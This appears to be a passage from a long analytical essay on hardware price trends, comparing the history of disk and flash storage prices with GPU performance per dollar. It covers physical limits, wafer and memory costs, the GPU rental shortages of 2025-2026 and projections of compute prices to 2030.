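Bigger drives haven't always meant cheaper terabytes, though. WirelessMoves' *Price Per TB over the Last 5 Years* (2024) compares an 8 TB disk bought for €150 in 2020 with the cheapest 20 TB disk the blogger could find in 2024, which cost €396. The price per terabyte had risen from €18.75 to €19.80.

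### Why flash won in laptops and phones

Flash started with a much larger price disadvantage than most successor technologies do. In the early 2000s, a gigabyte of flash cost hundreds of dollars, while a gigabyte of disk cost only a few. *Flash Memory and SSD Prices From 2003 to 2014* (McCallum, 2014) shows flash still costing more per megabyte than disk.

An SSD's biggest advantage over a hard disk is speed. To read data, a disk has to move its arm to the right track and wait for the platter to turn. The 2006 drive in the table above took 8.5 milliseconds on average to move the arm. At 7,200 turns a minute, the average wait for the platter was another 4.2 milliseconds, so the drive could manage about 79 scattered reads a second. IBM's first disk drive, from 1956, took 600 milliseconds to move its arm. Over those 50 years, disk capacity grew 100,000-fold but arm speed only 71-fold. SSDs have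 no moving parts and respond in tens of microseconds, according to *On the Diversity of Memory and Storage Technologies* (2019), so they are hundreds of times as fast at scattered reads.

Flash was therefore already cheaper than disk long ago for people who need many small reads. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013) reports that disks had failed for twenty years to provide more accesses per second per dollar. *Rethinking Storage Management for Data Processing Pipelines in Cloud Data Centers* (2022) assumes that a disk can do up to 150 accesses a second and that flash costs ten times as much per byte. A job that needs 1 TB of temporary space and 3,000 accesses a second would then need either 20 disks or a single terabyte of flash. The paper found that about 70% of the shuffles it studied, the steps in which a large computation regroups its data, could use flash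 without costing more.

Flash also has a lower minimum price per drive. Even the smallest disk needs a motor, an arm, a head and a platter, whereas a small flash drive can consist of little more than a chip or two. In December 2020 the cheapest new desktop disk on one retail site cost $40 and held 500 GB, or $80 per terabyte. Suppose that a disk costs $35 plus $15 per terabyte, and a flash drive costs $5 plus $75 per terabyte:

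| Capacity | Disk | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 128 GB | $37 | $15 |
| 500 GB | $43 | $43 |
| 2 TB | $65 | $155 |
| 20 TB | $335 | $1,505 |

A phone maker who needs 128 GB would save money with flash, even though it costs five times as much per terabyte as hard disk storage. McCallum noticed the same effect with floppy disks. He kept them in his list despite their high price per megabyte because their low price per unit made disk storage affordable for ordinary people.

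Disk makers tried to follow customers into small devices by selling drives with platters 1 inch and 0.85 inches across. The largest held 12 GB and 8 GB respectively, and both sizes are now obsolete. Small disks were also fragile, because the head floats so close to the platter that a fall can make it hit the surface and destroy data. Flash saves less energy than people often assume. According to Computer Weekly, a working SSD often draws as much power as a disk or more, though it draws less when idle, which suits a laptop.

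Christensen's second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), describes a similar pattern among disks. New companies did better by rearranging the product, as with smaller drives, than by introducing better components. The smaller drives usually cost more per megabyte at first, but sold to makers of new kinds of computers who cared more about size. Flash entered the market the same way. Flash Memory Summit's *2023 Flash Memory Timeline* (2023) lists an early e-reader and prototype cameras among its first uses, along with a 20 MB flash drive from SunDisk that was a plug-in replacement for a small disk.

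### Storage prices in 2025 and 2026

Flash and hard disks seem to have come closest in price in October 2023, after a glut of flash. Computer Weekly's *Flash storage prices rise by 25% as manufacturers chase profitability*, an analysis of more than 30,000 drive prices, put the average at $75 per terabyte for flash and just under $50 for disks. Flash was still about 50% more expensive, and this comparison understates the gap, because the average disk on sale cost far more per terabyte than the cheapest large ones. Flash makers then cut supply, and within a few months the average flash price was $95 per terabyte.

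Disks had an unusually good year just before the AI boom reached them. The programmer Niall Douglas has compared US prices every June since 2012, and in 2025 he found disks 28% cheaper than a year earlier and SSDs 9% more expensive, as Niall (2025), in *Niall’s virtual diary archives*, reports. He attributed most of the fall to a slump in demand for disks. Then AI companies started buying storage on a very large scale. VDURA gives these prices for 30 TB data-center drives:

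| Quarter | Flash (TLC) | Disk | Flash price relative to disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $3,460 | $495 | 7.0 |
| Q4 2025 | $7,765 | $580 | 13.4 |
| Q1 2026 | $17,500 | $755 | 23.2 |
| Q2 2026 | $18,900 | $1,158 | 16.3 |
| Q3 2026 | $22,600 | $1,216 | 18.6 |

VDURA sells systems that combine flash with disks, so it benefits if all-flash systems look expensive. Its numbers are also not entirely consistent. In April, VDURA (2026) gave the flash drive's first-quarter price as $10,950, which would make the ratio 14.5 instead of 23.2. Its price for the denser QLC drives is exactly 80% of the TLC price in every quarter, which suggests that VDURA calculated it from the TLC price.

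Other reports agree about the direction. Tom's Hardware's *SSDs now cost 16x more than HDDs* says that the flash maker Kioxia expects the shortage to last into 2027 and that buyers face two-year waits for hard disks. Gear Live (2026) quotes the head of Western Digital, a disk maker that earns 89% of its revenue from cloud companies, as saying in effect that it had sold its whole output for 2026. Some people who couldn't afford SSDs bought hard disks instead, which added to demand. Gear Live mentions a 4 TB disk at $240, or $60 per terabyte, which is more, before adjusting for inflation, than the $50 per terabyte that EB Misfit reported in 2010.

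### Forecasts of a price crossover

The 2013 physics report predicted that flash would fall from about ten times the price of disk to about three times within ten years. By average retail prices in 2023, the gap had narrowed even further, but among large data-center drives, flash still cost seven times as much as disk in 2025. The report also correctly predicted that flash would not eliminate disks in the foreseeable future. It argued that companies could hardly build enough chip factories, at several billion dollars each, to replace all the disks in the world.

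Later forecasters were bolder. In 2023, when flash prices were falling fast, TechRadar suggested that disks could be nearing obsolescence by Christmas, but flash prices rose by a quarter before the year ended. Also in 2023, Pure Storage, which sells flash systems, predicted that nobody would sell disks after 2028, according to *RAID Organizations for Improved Reliability and Performance* (2024). Floyer conceded in 2025 that disks were still cheaper, but expected them to be obsolete before 2030. Neither of the last two deadlines has passed, but one of Western Digital's largest customers has already signed a contract for disks in 2028.

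*CSPs' shift to eSSDs set to cause QLC NAND Flash shortage* (NewMaxx, 2025) relayed a DigiTimes forecast from September 2025 that American cloud companies would start replacing disks with SSDs on a large scale in 2026. The forecast correctly predicted a shortage of flash, but it also predicted that the price gap between SSDs and disks would narrow to about threefold, and a year later the gap was more than 18-fold. More demand may lower the cost of flash in the long run, as Wright's law implies, but it raises the price until new factories are built, which takes years.

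Even in normal times, flash and disk costs have fallen at such similar rates that flash would take decades to become as cheap as disk. The 2022 data-center paper estimates that flash costs fall by 10 to 15% a year. If flash falls by 12.5% a year and disk by 7%, a sevenfold gap takes about 32 years to close. Small changes in either rate greatly change that date, and Douglas writes in *Pages tagged #ssdsvsharddrives* that at the rates he was then seeing, SSDs would never catch up.

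Forecasters who care about total cost don't need to wait for SSDs to match hard disks on price per gigabyte. An earlier version of the RAID survey, *RAID Organizations for Improved Reliability and Performance* (2023), says that buyers should prefer SSDs once they cost less than five times as much per gigabyte as hard disks, because SSDs save on power and other running costs. By that rule, SSDs were the better buy at average 2023 prices, but no longer were by 2026.

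### What flash did to the cost trend

A chart of the lowest price per terabyte does not show the arrival of flash. Disks had the lowest price before flash arrived and still had it after flash had taken over most consumer devices, and the line flattened even as flash spread. A chart of accesses per second per dollar would show an enormous jump. Flash succeeded because many customers cared more about speed, size and a low price per drive than about the price per terabyte, while customers who wanted cheap bulk storage kept buying disks.

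This counts against the strong form of succession, in which a new technology keeps the same cost trend going. Its supporters can still say that the true successor to disk hasn't arrived, but the wait has already lasted 15 years, and a buyer in 2025 paid several hundred times the price implied by the old trend.

The same could happen with AI chips. AI developers might switch to a new kind of chip because it uses less electricity or moves data faster, but if its price per FLOP/s were as high as a GPU's, the switch would not raise performance per dollar.

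## The case that the trend is slowing

Disk storage got steadily cheaper for years, and then its price almost stopped falling, so a long record of growth in GPU performance per dollar doesn't guarantee more of it. People who expect a slowdown argue that transistors can't shrink much further, that smaller ones no longer cost much less, and that memory has become the expensive part of an AI chip. GPU rental prices also rose a lot in 2026, though shortages can explain most of that.

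### How small transistors can get

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), estimates when transistors will stop shrinking. They studied 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all the growth in FP32 speed. They then extended both trends until each reached a limit. For transistor size, they set a hard boundary at 0.7 nm, which is only a few atoms, and thought the true limit was probably below 3 nm. For cores, the limit was the number of transistors each core needs. Past GPUs used at least 600,000 per core, and those used for machine learning at least 2.4 million.

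In 1,000 runs of the model with different values for the limits, the median date for transistors to stop shrinking was 2030, and the median date for reaching the limit on cores was 2033. The model projects that the fastest GPUs will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP32. That is 1.5 to 15 times the speed of an H100, which does about 67 trillion without its Tensor Cores.

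The ceiling is less relevant to AI than it looks, because the model leaves out Tensor Cores, which already let a B300 do 2,250 trillion FP16 operations a second. It also leaves out stacked chips and assumes that transistors keep shrinking at their old pace until they hit the limit. The conversion into cost seems wrong too. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu put the final GPUs at 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar over three years of use. A GPU running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s does only about 10²² operations in three years, so it would have to cost about a dollar to reach even the low end of that range.

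Other forecasts vary widely. In 2022 the chip industry's technology roadmap, the IRDS, projected that transistor shrinking would level off around 2028. Veedrac (2021) thought engineers could still fit 20 to 100 times as many transistors into the same area, depending on how well stacking works. Ajeya Cotra expected computing to become about a million times cheaper than in 2020 before prices level off, but she also counted gains from specialized chips and cheaper manufacturing.

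The GPU model measures transistors by the name of the process node, but neighboring gates on a 3 nm chip are actually 48 nm apart (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). The size of atoms is therefore not the immediate obstacle. In the roadmap, however, this distance falls only to 38 nm by 2037. If transistors shrank that much in both directions, 1.6 times as many would fit in the same area, whereas 15 years of Moore's law would multiply the number by about 180.

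### Landauer's limit and the energy left to save

Heat limits how much work a chip can do, so future chips need to use less energy per operation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that there is a minimum. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k_B T ln 2

of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary logic circuits erase information all the time. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, there are three possible pairs of inputs, and nobody can tell from the output which one it was.

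An H100 does 989 trillion FP16 operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 250 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit. The gap comes from both the number of transistor switches per operation and the energy per switch. The chip has about 148,000 transistors for every operation it completes per clock tick. If 10% of them switch each tick, which is typical, each operation takes about 15,000 switches, and each switch uses about 17,000 times the minimum, including the energy for wires and memory.

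No ordinary chip could close the whole gap. If a transistor stored a bit with only Landauer's minimum energy, random heat would keep flipping it, so reliable storage takes perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. The chip also has to charge the wires between transistors, which probably use more energy than the transistors themselves. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate a practical limit by adding the two:

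energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (*C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²).

*N* is the number of wires charged, *L* their average length, *C* their capacitance per unit of length and *V* the voltage.

| Quantity | Recent chips | Range assumed at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | – | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches (and wires) per 4-bit operation | – | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance per centimeter of wire | 2 picofarads | 0.2 to 2 picofarads |
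| Length of wire per transistor | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Voltage | about 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

They drew values at random from these ranges many times. The average result was a chip about 200 times as efficient as an H100, and one standard deviation either way gives 40 to 1,000 times.

How long that room lasts depends on how fast efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a rate of roughly 40% a year for leading chips but also a doubling time of 2.7 years, which works out to only 29% a year. The speed and power trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's data-center GPUs imply 55% a year in FP16, because power use doubled only every 15 years. The table shows when each rate would use up the remaining room, counting from the H100's release in 2022.

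| Efficiency growth a year | 40-fold room | 200-fold room | 1,000-fold room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 2036 | 2043 | 2049 |
| 40% | 2033 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 55% | 2030 | 2034 | 2038 |

By this estimate, chips are unlikely to reach the energy limit before 2030. Progress could still slow well before then, because some quantities in the formula have hardly changed. Wire capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimeter since 2007, and the roadmap projects no improvement for another 15 years. If voltage falls to the roadmap's projected 0.6 volts and wires shorten in proportion to its projected gate spacing, the energy needed to charge a wire would fall by a factor of only 1.7 by 2037. Most further savings would have to come from chip designs that need fewer switches per operation.

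Electricity is still a small part of what buyers pay. Ho and colleagues calculate that running a $30,000 H100 for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If performance per dollar rose tenfold with no gain in energy efficiency, buyers would spend as much on electricity as on chips. After that, even free chips could at most halve the total cost. The estimate covers only conventional digital chips, not reversible, analog or optical computing.

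### Whether transistors still get cheaper

For decades, each new process node put about twice as many transistors on a wafer that cost only somewhat more to make. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* argues that this has ended, citing data from the consultancy International Business Strategies. Buyers who don't care about price can still get exponentially denser chips, but density at the best available price stopped rising more than a decade ago. People in the industry often date the change to the 28 nm node, which entered production in 2011.

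The cost of a transistor depends on three things that a buyer of wafers can estimate:

cost per transistor = wafer price / (dies per wafer × yield × transistors per die).

Epoch AI estimates that a wafer is priced at $17,000 for the TSMC process that NVIDIA uses for Blackwell. A wafer holds about 60 large dies, which are the individual chips cut from it, and Epoch AI estimates that the yield, the share of these dies that work, is about 60%. If each die has 80 billion transistors, as an H100 does, the cost is $17,000 / (60 × 0.6 × 80 billion), or about $5.90 per billion transistors. Epoch AI's range for yield is 40% to 70%. The cost would be $8.90 at the low end and $5.10 at the high end.

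The H100 has 11.3 times as many transistors as the K20X, a 28 nm GPU, on about 1.45 times as much silicon, so it is 7.8 times as dense. TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so the other prices in this table are assumptions, as are the densities of the future process. The yield is 60% throughout.

| Process | Wafer price | Density (H100 = 1) | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $3,000 (assumed) | 0.13 | $8.10 |
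| TSMC's process for Blackwell | $17,000 | 1 | $5.90 |
| A future process, cheaper wafer | $20,000 (assumed) | 1.5 | $4.60 |
| A future process, expensive wafer | $30,000 (assumed) | 1.5 | $6.90 |

With these numbers, the cost per transistor fell by about 27% in ten years, or 3% a year. If the wafer price had stayed the same, it would have fallen by 87%. If a 28 nm wafer cost only $2,200, the cost per transistor would not have fallen. A future process that is 1.5 times as dense will lower the cost per transistor only if its wafers cost less than about $25,500.

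Expensive factories are one reason wafer prices rise. In the earlier example of a $20 billion factory, writing off the building and its machines added $8,000 to the cost of each wafer, almost half of today's $17,000 price. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, so chip makers can't get a better price from another supplier.

But performance per dollar kept growing through the years when transistors hardly got cheaper, because designers got more performance from each one. Transistors are also a small part of a GPU's price. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, NVIDIA earns a margin of about 80% on the chip, which implies a price of about $32,000. The B200 has two large dies, so by the calculation above, its logic costs about $940, or 3% of the price. Doubling the number of transistors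 at the same cost per transistor would add about $940, which NVIDIA could easily absorb as long as its margin stays this high.

Transistor costs would matter more if competition cut GPU makers' profit margins. Designers have also already used up some of their best options for making chips faster, such as shorter number formats. If future chips need more transistors for each gain in speed, buyers will eventually notice that transistors are no longer getting cheaper.

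### Memory, packaging and power

The V100 example in the first section showed that a chip working on one input at a time spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. The same happens when a GPU generates text for only a few users.

Suppose a chip does 1,000 trillion operations a second, reads 4 trillion bytes a second, and runs a model with 60 billion weights of one byte each. To generate a token (a word or part of a word), it reads every weight once, which takes 15 milliseconds. For each user, it also does two operations per weight, which takes 0.12 milliseconds. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower task determines the total time.

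| Users served together | Arithmetic | Reading weights | Time per token | Time with twice the FLOP/s | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 ms | 15 ms | 15 ms | 15 ms | none |
| 50 | 6 ms | 15 ms | 15 ms | 15 ms | none |
| 200 | 24 ms | 15 ms | 24 ms | 15 ms | 1.6 times |
| 500 | 60 ms | 15 ms | 60 ms | 30 ms | 2 times |

Doubling a chip's FLOP/s helps only if enough people use the chip at the same time. Real chips do worse than the table suggests because they also read stored data about each user's conversation, which takes longer as the number of users grows.

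*Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, reports that arithmetic speed in short number formats rose at least 56-fold from the A100 to Rubin, while memory bandwidth rose only 11-fold. Shorter formats narrow this gap. A user who also switched from 16-bit to 4-bit weights could read 44 times as many weights per second, because each weight is a quarter as long. If formats can't get much shorter, further gains will depend on bandwidth itself, which has improved slowly per dollar.

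Memory has also become the most expensive part of an AI chip. HBM accounts for $2,900 of the B200's estimated production cost of $6,400. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of component spending across NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while logic's share stayed at 13 to 14%.

More memory and more expensive packaging can raise a chip's cost without increasing its arithmetic speed. The B300 has 288 GB of HBM, 96 GB more than the B200, which adds $1,440 at $15 per GB. Epoch AI also assumes that the B300's packaging costs 25 to 40% more, which adds roughly $300 to $400. The B300 therefore costs over a quarter more to make than the B200 but is no faster in FP16.

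Packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI estimates that 65% to 95% of Blackwell packages work, and a failed package wastes its dies and memory. At an 80% success rate, discarded parts add about $950 to the cost of each working B200, as much as its own logic dies cost. Better yields could recover some of this money, so packaging is one area where experience may still lower costs.

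Electricity limits how many chips companies can run. Bain (2025), a consultancy, says that new power plants and transmission lines can take four years or longer. A data center that can't get more power can add computing capacity only by switching to more efficient chips, however cheap the others become. A power shortage doesn't directly raise chip prices, though, and could even lower them if customers can't get the electricity to run more chips.

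### The shortages of 2025 and 2026

AI companies have run into one shortage after another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its capacity and the shortage eased, but then memory became scarce. In 2025 the four big AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. They could get more logic by outbidding phone and computer makers, but more HBM required new factories.

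In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to continue through 2027. All three HBM makers had nearly sold out, and some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. Reuters reported in August that SK Hynix's chief executive expected the shortage to last through 2030. His company profits from high memory prices, but he also knows its expansion plans better than outsiders do.

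GPU rental prices rose sharply in the same period. The table combines figures from the data firm Silicon Data, reported in the Russian news article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026); Ornn's rental index, as quoted by the investor Tunguz; and Nebius's list prices, from Asianet Newsable.

| Data from | Chip | Earlier rent per hour in 2026 | Later rent per hour in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | H100 | just under $2 (January) | close to $3 (August) |
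| Silicon Data | B200 | just under $5 (January) | $5.50 to $5.80 (August) |
| Ornn | B200 | $2.31 (early March) | $4.95 (April) |
| Nebius | H200 | $4.50 (September) | $5.40 (October) |
| Nebius | B200 | $7.15 (September) | $8.50 (October) |
| Nebius | B300 | $7.85 (September) | $9.50 (October) |

The sources show rents rising but differ on how high they are. Ornn's price for a B200 in March was less than half of Silicon Data's price in January. Ornn's later figures show B200 rents up 120% between January and October, according to Asianet Newsable.

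Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. But this group includes the B300, released in 2025, so part of the increase comes from more expensive chips joining the group. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose much less, from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for older ones fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

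For people who rent GPUs, computing became more expensive in 2026. H100 rents rose 35% from January to October, so a dollar bought 26% less computing. New chips didn't help much. At Nebius's October prices, a B200 costs 1.9 times as much per hour as an H100 and is 2.3 times as fast in FP16, so it offers 20% more speed per dollar. Compared with an H100 at September's price, the B200 offers only 3% more.

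Most of this increase must come from scarcity. Today's data centers use H100s made months or years ago, so higher rents for them can't reflect higher manufacturing costs. Ornn's price for the B200 more than doubled in six weeks, far faster than manufacturing costs could change. Demand is the likely cause. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that a customer in China offered 100,000 yuan a month for each H100 server in early September, well above the going rate, and still couldn't find any.

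Rental prices for different contract lengths could help show how long renters expect the GPU shortage to last. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes an index that tracks these prices, from on-demand use to five-year contracts. Renters who expected the shortage to end soon would pay a lot for a GPU today but refuse to lock in that price for five years, so if five-year rents rise as much as short-term ones, customers probably expect the shortage to last.

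Expensive memory will also affect the purchase price of new GPUs, but how much depends on NVIDIA. If HBM doubled in price, a B200 would cost about $2,900 more to make. If NVIDIA added only that amount to the price, the price would rise by 9%. To keep its 80% margin, NVIDIA would have to raise the price by 45%. Either increase could disappear once memory makers build enough factories. Each generation's larger memory is a more lasting cost, because AI developers need the extra memory even when it is cheap.

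### What would show a slowdown

The best evidence against a slowdown is that performance per dollar nearly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described performance per dollar as doubling about every 2.5 years, and Blackwell as continuing that pattern.

But the series that shows the jump ends in December 2025, before most of the increase in rents. Epoch AI uses a single price across all quarters for nearly every chip, so the series wouldn't reflect a price increase on a chip already on sale. It therefore can't show whether the memory shortage has since undone some of the gain.

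A single disappointing generation would be weak evidence of a slowdown, because the H100 was only modestly better value than discounted A100s and Blackwell followed it. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. At the long-run FP16 rate of 41% a year, performance per dollar should grow about fourfold over two generations, or four years. If Rubin and its successor together less than doubled it, growth would have fallen below 19% a year, lower than any of the recent estimates for GPUs. The comparison would have to use one number format and the prices customers actually pay. If a shortage was still inflating those prices, the comparison would also have to consider manufacturing costs.

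A slowdown might show up in production costs before it shows up in prices, because NVIDIA could absorb higher costs for a while by accepting a lower margin. By the estimates above, a B200 costs about $2.80 to make per trillion FP16 operations per second, and a B300 about $3.60. If Rubin's cost per unit of speed is also no lower than the B200's once memory is plentiful again, later price cuts would have to come mainly out of profits.

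## What each view implies for the price of compute by 2030

If performance per dollar keeps growing at the average rate for GPUs since 2006, computing that cost $1 million in 2025 will cost about $245,000 in 2030. Under the other accounts of the trend, it would cost between $24,000 and $700,000. Most of that spread depends on how fast chip sales grow and on whether progress would slow if they stopped growing.

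### From a growth rate to a price in 2030

The projections in this section are calculated from growth rates and are not published forecasts. A quantity that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(5/*d*) in five years. For the 470 GPUs in the 2022 dataset, performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which gives a factor of 4.1. For the average AI chip bought since 2023, it improved by 49% a year, which gives 1.49⁵, or a factor of 7.3. (Rounding the doubling time to 1.7 years gives 7.7.) The 0.93-year doubling time from the LessWrong post gives a factor of 42, without the further acceleration its author expected.

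Under Wright's law, performance per dollar grows each year by a factor of *G*^*b*, where *G* is the yearly growth factor of cumulative production. The 21% learning rate calculated earlier for AI chips gives *b* = 0.334. If cumulative computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, performance per dollar will grow by about 49% a year (3.3^0.334 = 1.49). This necessarily matches the recent trend, because the learning rate was calculated from it. If cumulative computing power grows only 1.5-fold a year, performance per dollar will grow by about 14% a year (1.5^0.334 = 1.145).

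| Assumption | Growth a year | Gain, 2025–2030 | Cost in 2030 of computing that cost $1 million in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 0.93 years | 111% | 42-fold | $24,000 |
| Trend in AI chips bought since 2023 | 49% | 7.3-fold | $136,000 |
| Trend in GPUs since 2006 | 33% | 4.1-fold | $245,000 |
| Wright's law, production grows 3.3-fold a year | 49% | 7.3-fold | $136,000 |
| Wright's law, growth in production falls steadily from 3.3-fold to 1.5-fold | 49%, falling to 14% | 3.8-fold | $263,000 |
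| Wright's law, production grows 1.5-fold a year | 14% | 2.0-fold | $510,000 |
| A slowdown as sharp as that of hard disks after 2010 | 8% | 1.4-fold | $700,000 |

If production growth slows gradually, Wright's law implies almost the same price in 2030 as the long-run GPU trend. Combining the two explanations gives a similar result. If half of the recent improvement came from outside progress, as in the wartime data, and production growth dropped to 1.5-fold a year, performance per dollar would still grow 31% a year, again a 3.8-fold gain over five years.

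Production growth has already slowed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still reported in November 2026 that sales were growing 2.5-fold a year. If they keep growing at that rate, the 21% learning rate implies that performance per dollar will eventually grow by 36% a year, or 4.6-fold in five years.

These gains look less dramatic next to the differences in performance per dollar between buyers today. At the price Google paid, its TPU v6e offered 2.6 times the performance per dollar of the average AI chip at the end of 2025.

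### How much cheaper hardware has contributed

AI developers can get more computing power by spending more or by getting more for each dollar, so

growth in computing power = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that from 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers in 16-bit formats grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year after inflation. So performance per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year. Over six years, better performance per dollar multiplied total performance by about 5, and higher spending multiplied it by about 47.

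The 1.3 is uncertain because many of the costs are estimates. Combining opposite ends of the two 90% confidence intervals gives a range of 1.14 to 1.5. The cost covers processors, network switches and other equipment as well as the AI chips, and value may improve at a different rate for each.

Other data allow the same division. Epoch AI reports that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Its quarterly estimates of chip spending and performance per dollar cover the whole market.

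| What grew | Computing power | Spending | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, per year, 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Training runs of leading language models, per year since 2020 | 5-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.4-fold |
| AI chips sold, 2023 to 2024 | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| AI chips sold, 2024 to 2025 | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold |

Spending accounted for most of the growth in every row but the last. In 2025 buyers spent about $196 billion on the chips in Epoch AI's data, up from $120 billion in 2024, but the switch to Blackwell contributed more to growth than the extra spending did. Spending may become the larger factor again. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic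 to grow about fourfold in 2026, so spending would account for most of OpenAI's growth.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if the trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 100 times the performance of xAI's Colossus, the largest in March 2025, and will cost $200 billion instead of $7 billion. Spending would grow about 29-fold, but performance per dollar only 3.5-fold. A developer with Colossus's budget in 2030 could therefore buy a machine with only three or four times its performance. The $200 billion machine would also need about 9 gigawatts of power and a data center costing another $90 billion, and cheaper chips would do little to reduce that cost.

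Forecasts of AI progress can be more sensitive to budgets than to chip prices. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's forecast of its computing budget up to 2030, in which growth slows. It estimates that the slower growth would delay the date when AI can complete tasks that take a person a month, with a 50% success rate, from 2029 to 2033. The paper describes this scenario as mainly illustrative.

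For people who use AI rather than buy chips, hardware also accounts for the smaller part of the fall in cost. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. For the models that offered the best value, it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To exclude the effect of competition, they looked at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can run them. After they also removed the decline in hardware prices, the cost still fell by a factor of about three a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Yet running the most capable models became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because they were bigger and did more computation per answer.

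### What AI forecasters assume

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast used a time trend in which performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or quadruples in five. That rate was a judgment between two earlier ones. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, she gives a doubling time of one to two years under Moore's law, which she says held reasonably well until the mid-2000s, and three to four years from about 2008 to 2018.

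*AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, defends this kind of extrapolation, arguing that forecasters should start from recent growth, investigate its causes and extend the trend. Investigating the causes matters because trends that have been growing together can lead to quite different prices once one of them changes, as the table of projections shows.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI could take over human work makes hardware progress depend on research effort instead. Davidson estimated from GPU data for 2006 to 2022 that hardware efficiency grows about 5.2 times as fast as research effort in the long run, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, builds on that estimate. In simplified form, its equation for hardware is

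growth rate = θ × *H*^(−0.077) × *R*^0.14 × *room left*.

*H* is the number of operations a dollar of hardware can do in a year, *R* is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant set so that growth starts at 27.5% a year. The negative exponent on *H* makes each improvement harder than the last. The "room left" starts at 1 and falls to 0 as *H* approaches a physical ceiling.

Epoch AI starts *H* at 10¹⁸, based on the speed and price of an H100, and sets the ceiling at 10²³. It calculated the ceiling from an estimate of the minimum energy per operation, assuming that electricity costs one cent per kilowatt-hour and chips last ten years. The minimum energy is for 4-bit numbers, while the H100's speed is for 16-bit ones. Using 16-bit numbers for both would lower the ceiling about tenfold but hardly change the result for 2030.

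The research budget has surprisingly little effect as well. Solving the equation with Epoch AI's default values gives these gains over five years:

| Research spending from 2025 on | Gain in performance per dollar by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Stays at $100 billion a year | 3.4-fold |
| Doubles at once, then stays constant | 3.9-fold |
| Rises tenfold at once, then stays constant | 5.2-fold |

Even ten times as much research produces less than the 7.3-fold gain from extending the recent trend, because Epoch AI assumes steeply diminishing returns. In its model, the growth rate is proportional to the research budget raised to the power of 0.14, so doubling the budget raises the growth rate by only 10%. Epoch AI chose this exponent partly by analogy with research on a chess program, and considers values from 0.0625 to 1 plausible. The $100 billion figure is also rough, because Epoch AI extrapolated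 it from Intel's 2022 research budget by assuming a typical pattern of smaller budgets at about 100 other firms.

The compute forecast from AI 2027, published in April 2025, uses a time trend but adjusts it for demand. It assumes in one place that performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and in a footnote that it averages about 1.4-fold. It bases these rates partly on the B200, which was expected to have 2.5 times the H100's performance at 1.3 times the price, a 1.9-fold gain in about 20 months. For 2027, however, it assumes growth of only 20%, because AI companies will be competing for chips and pushing up prices.

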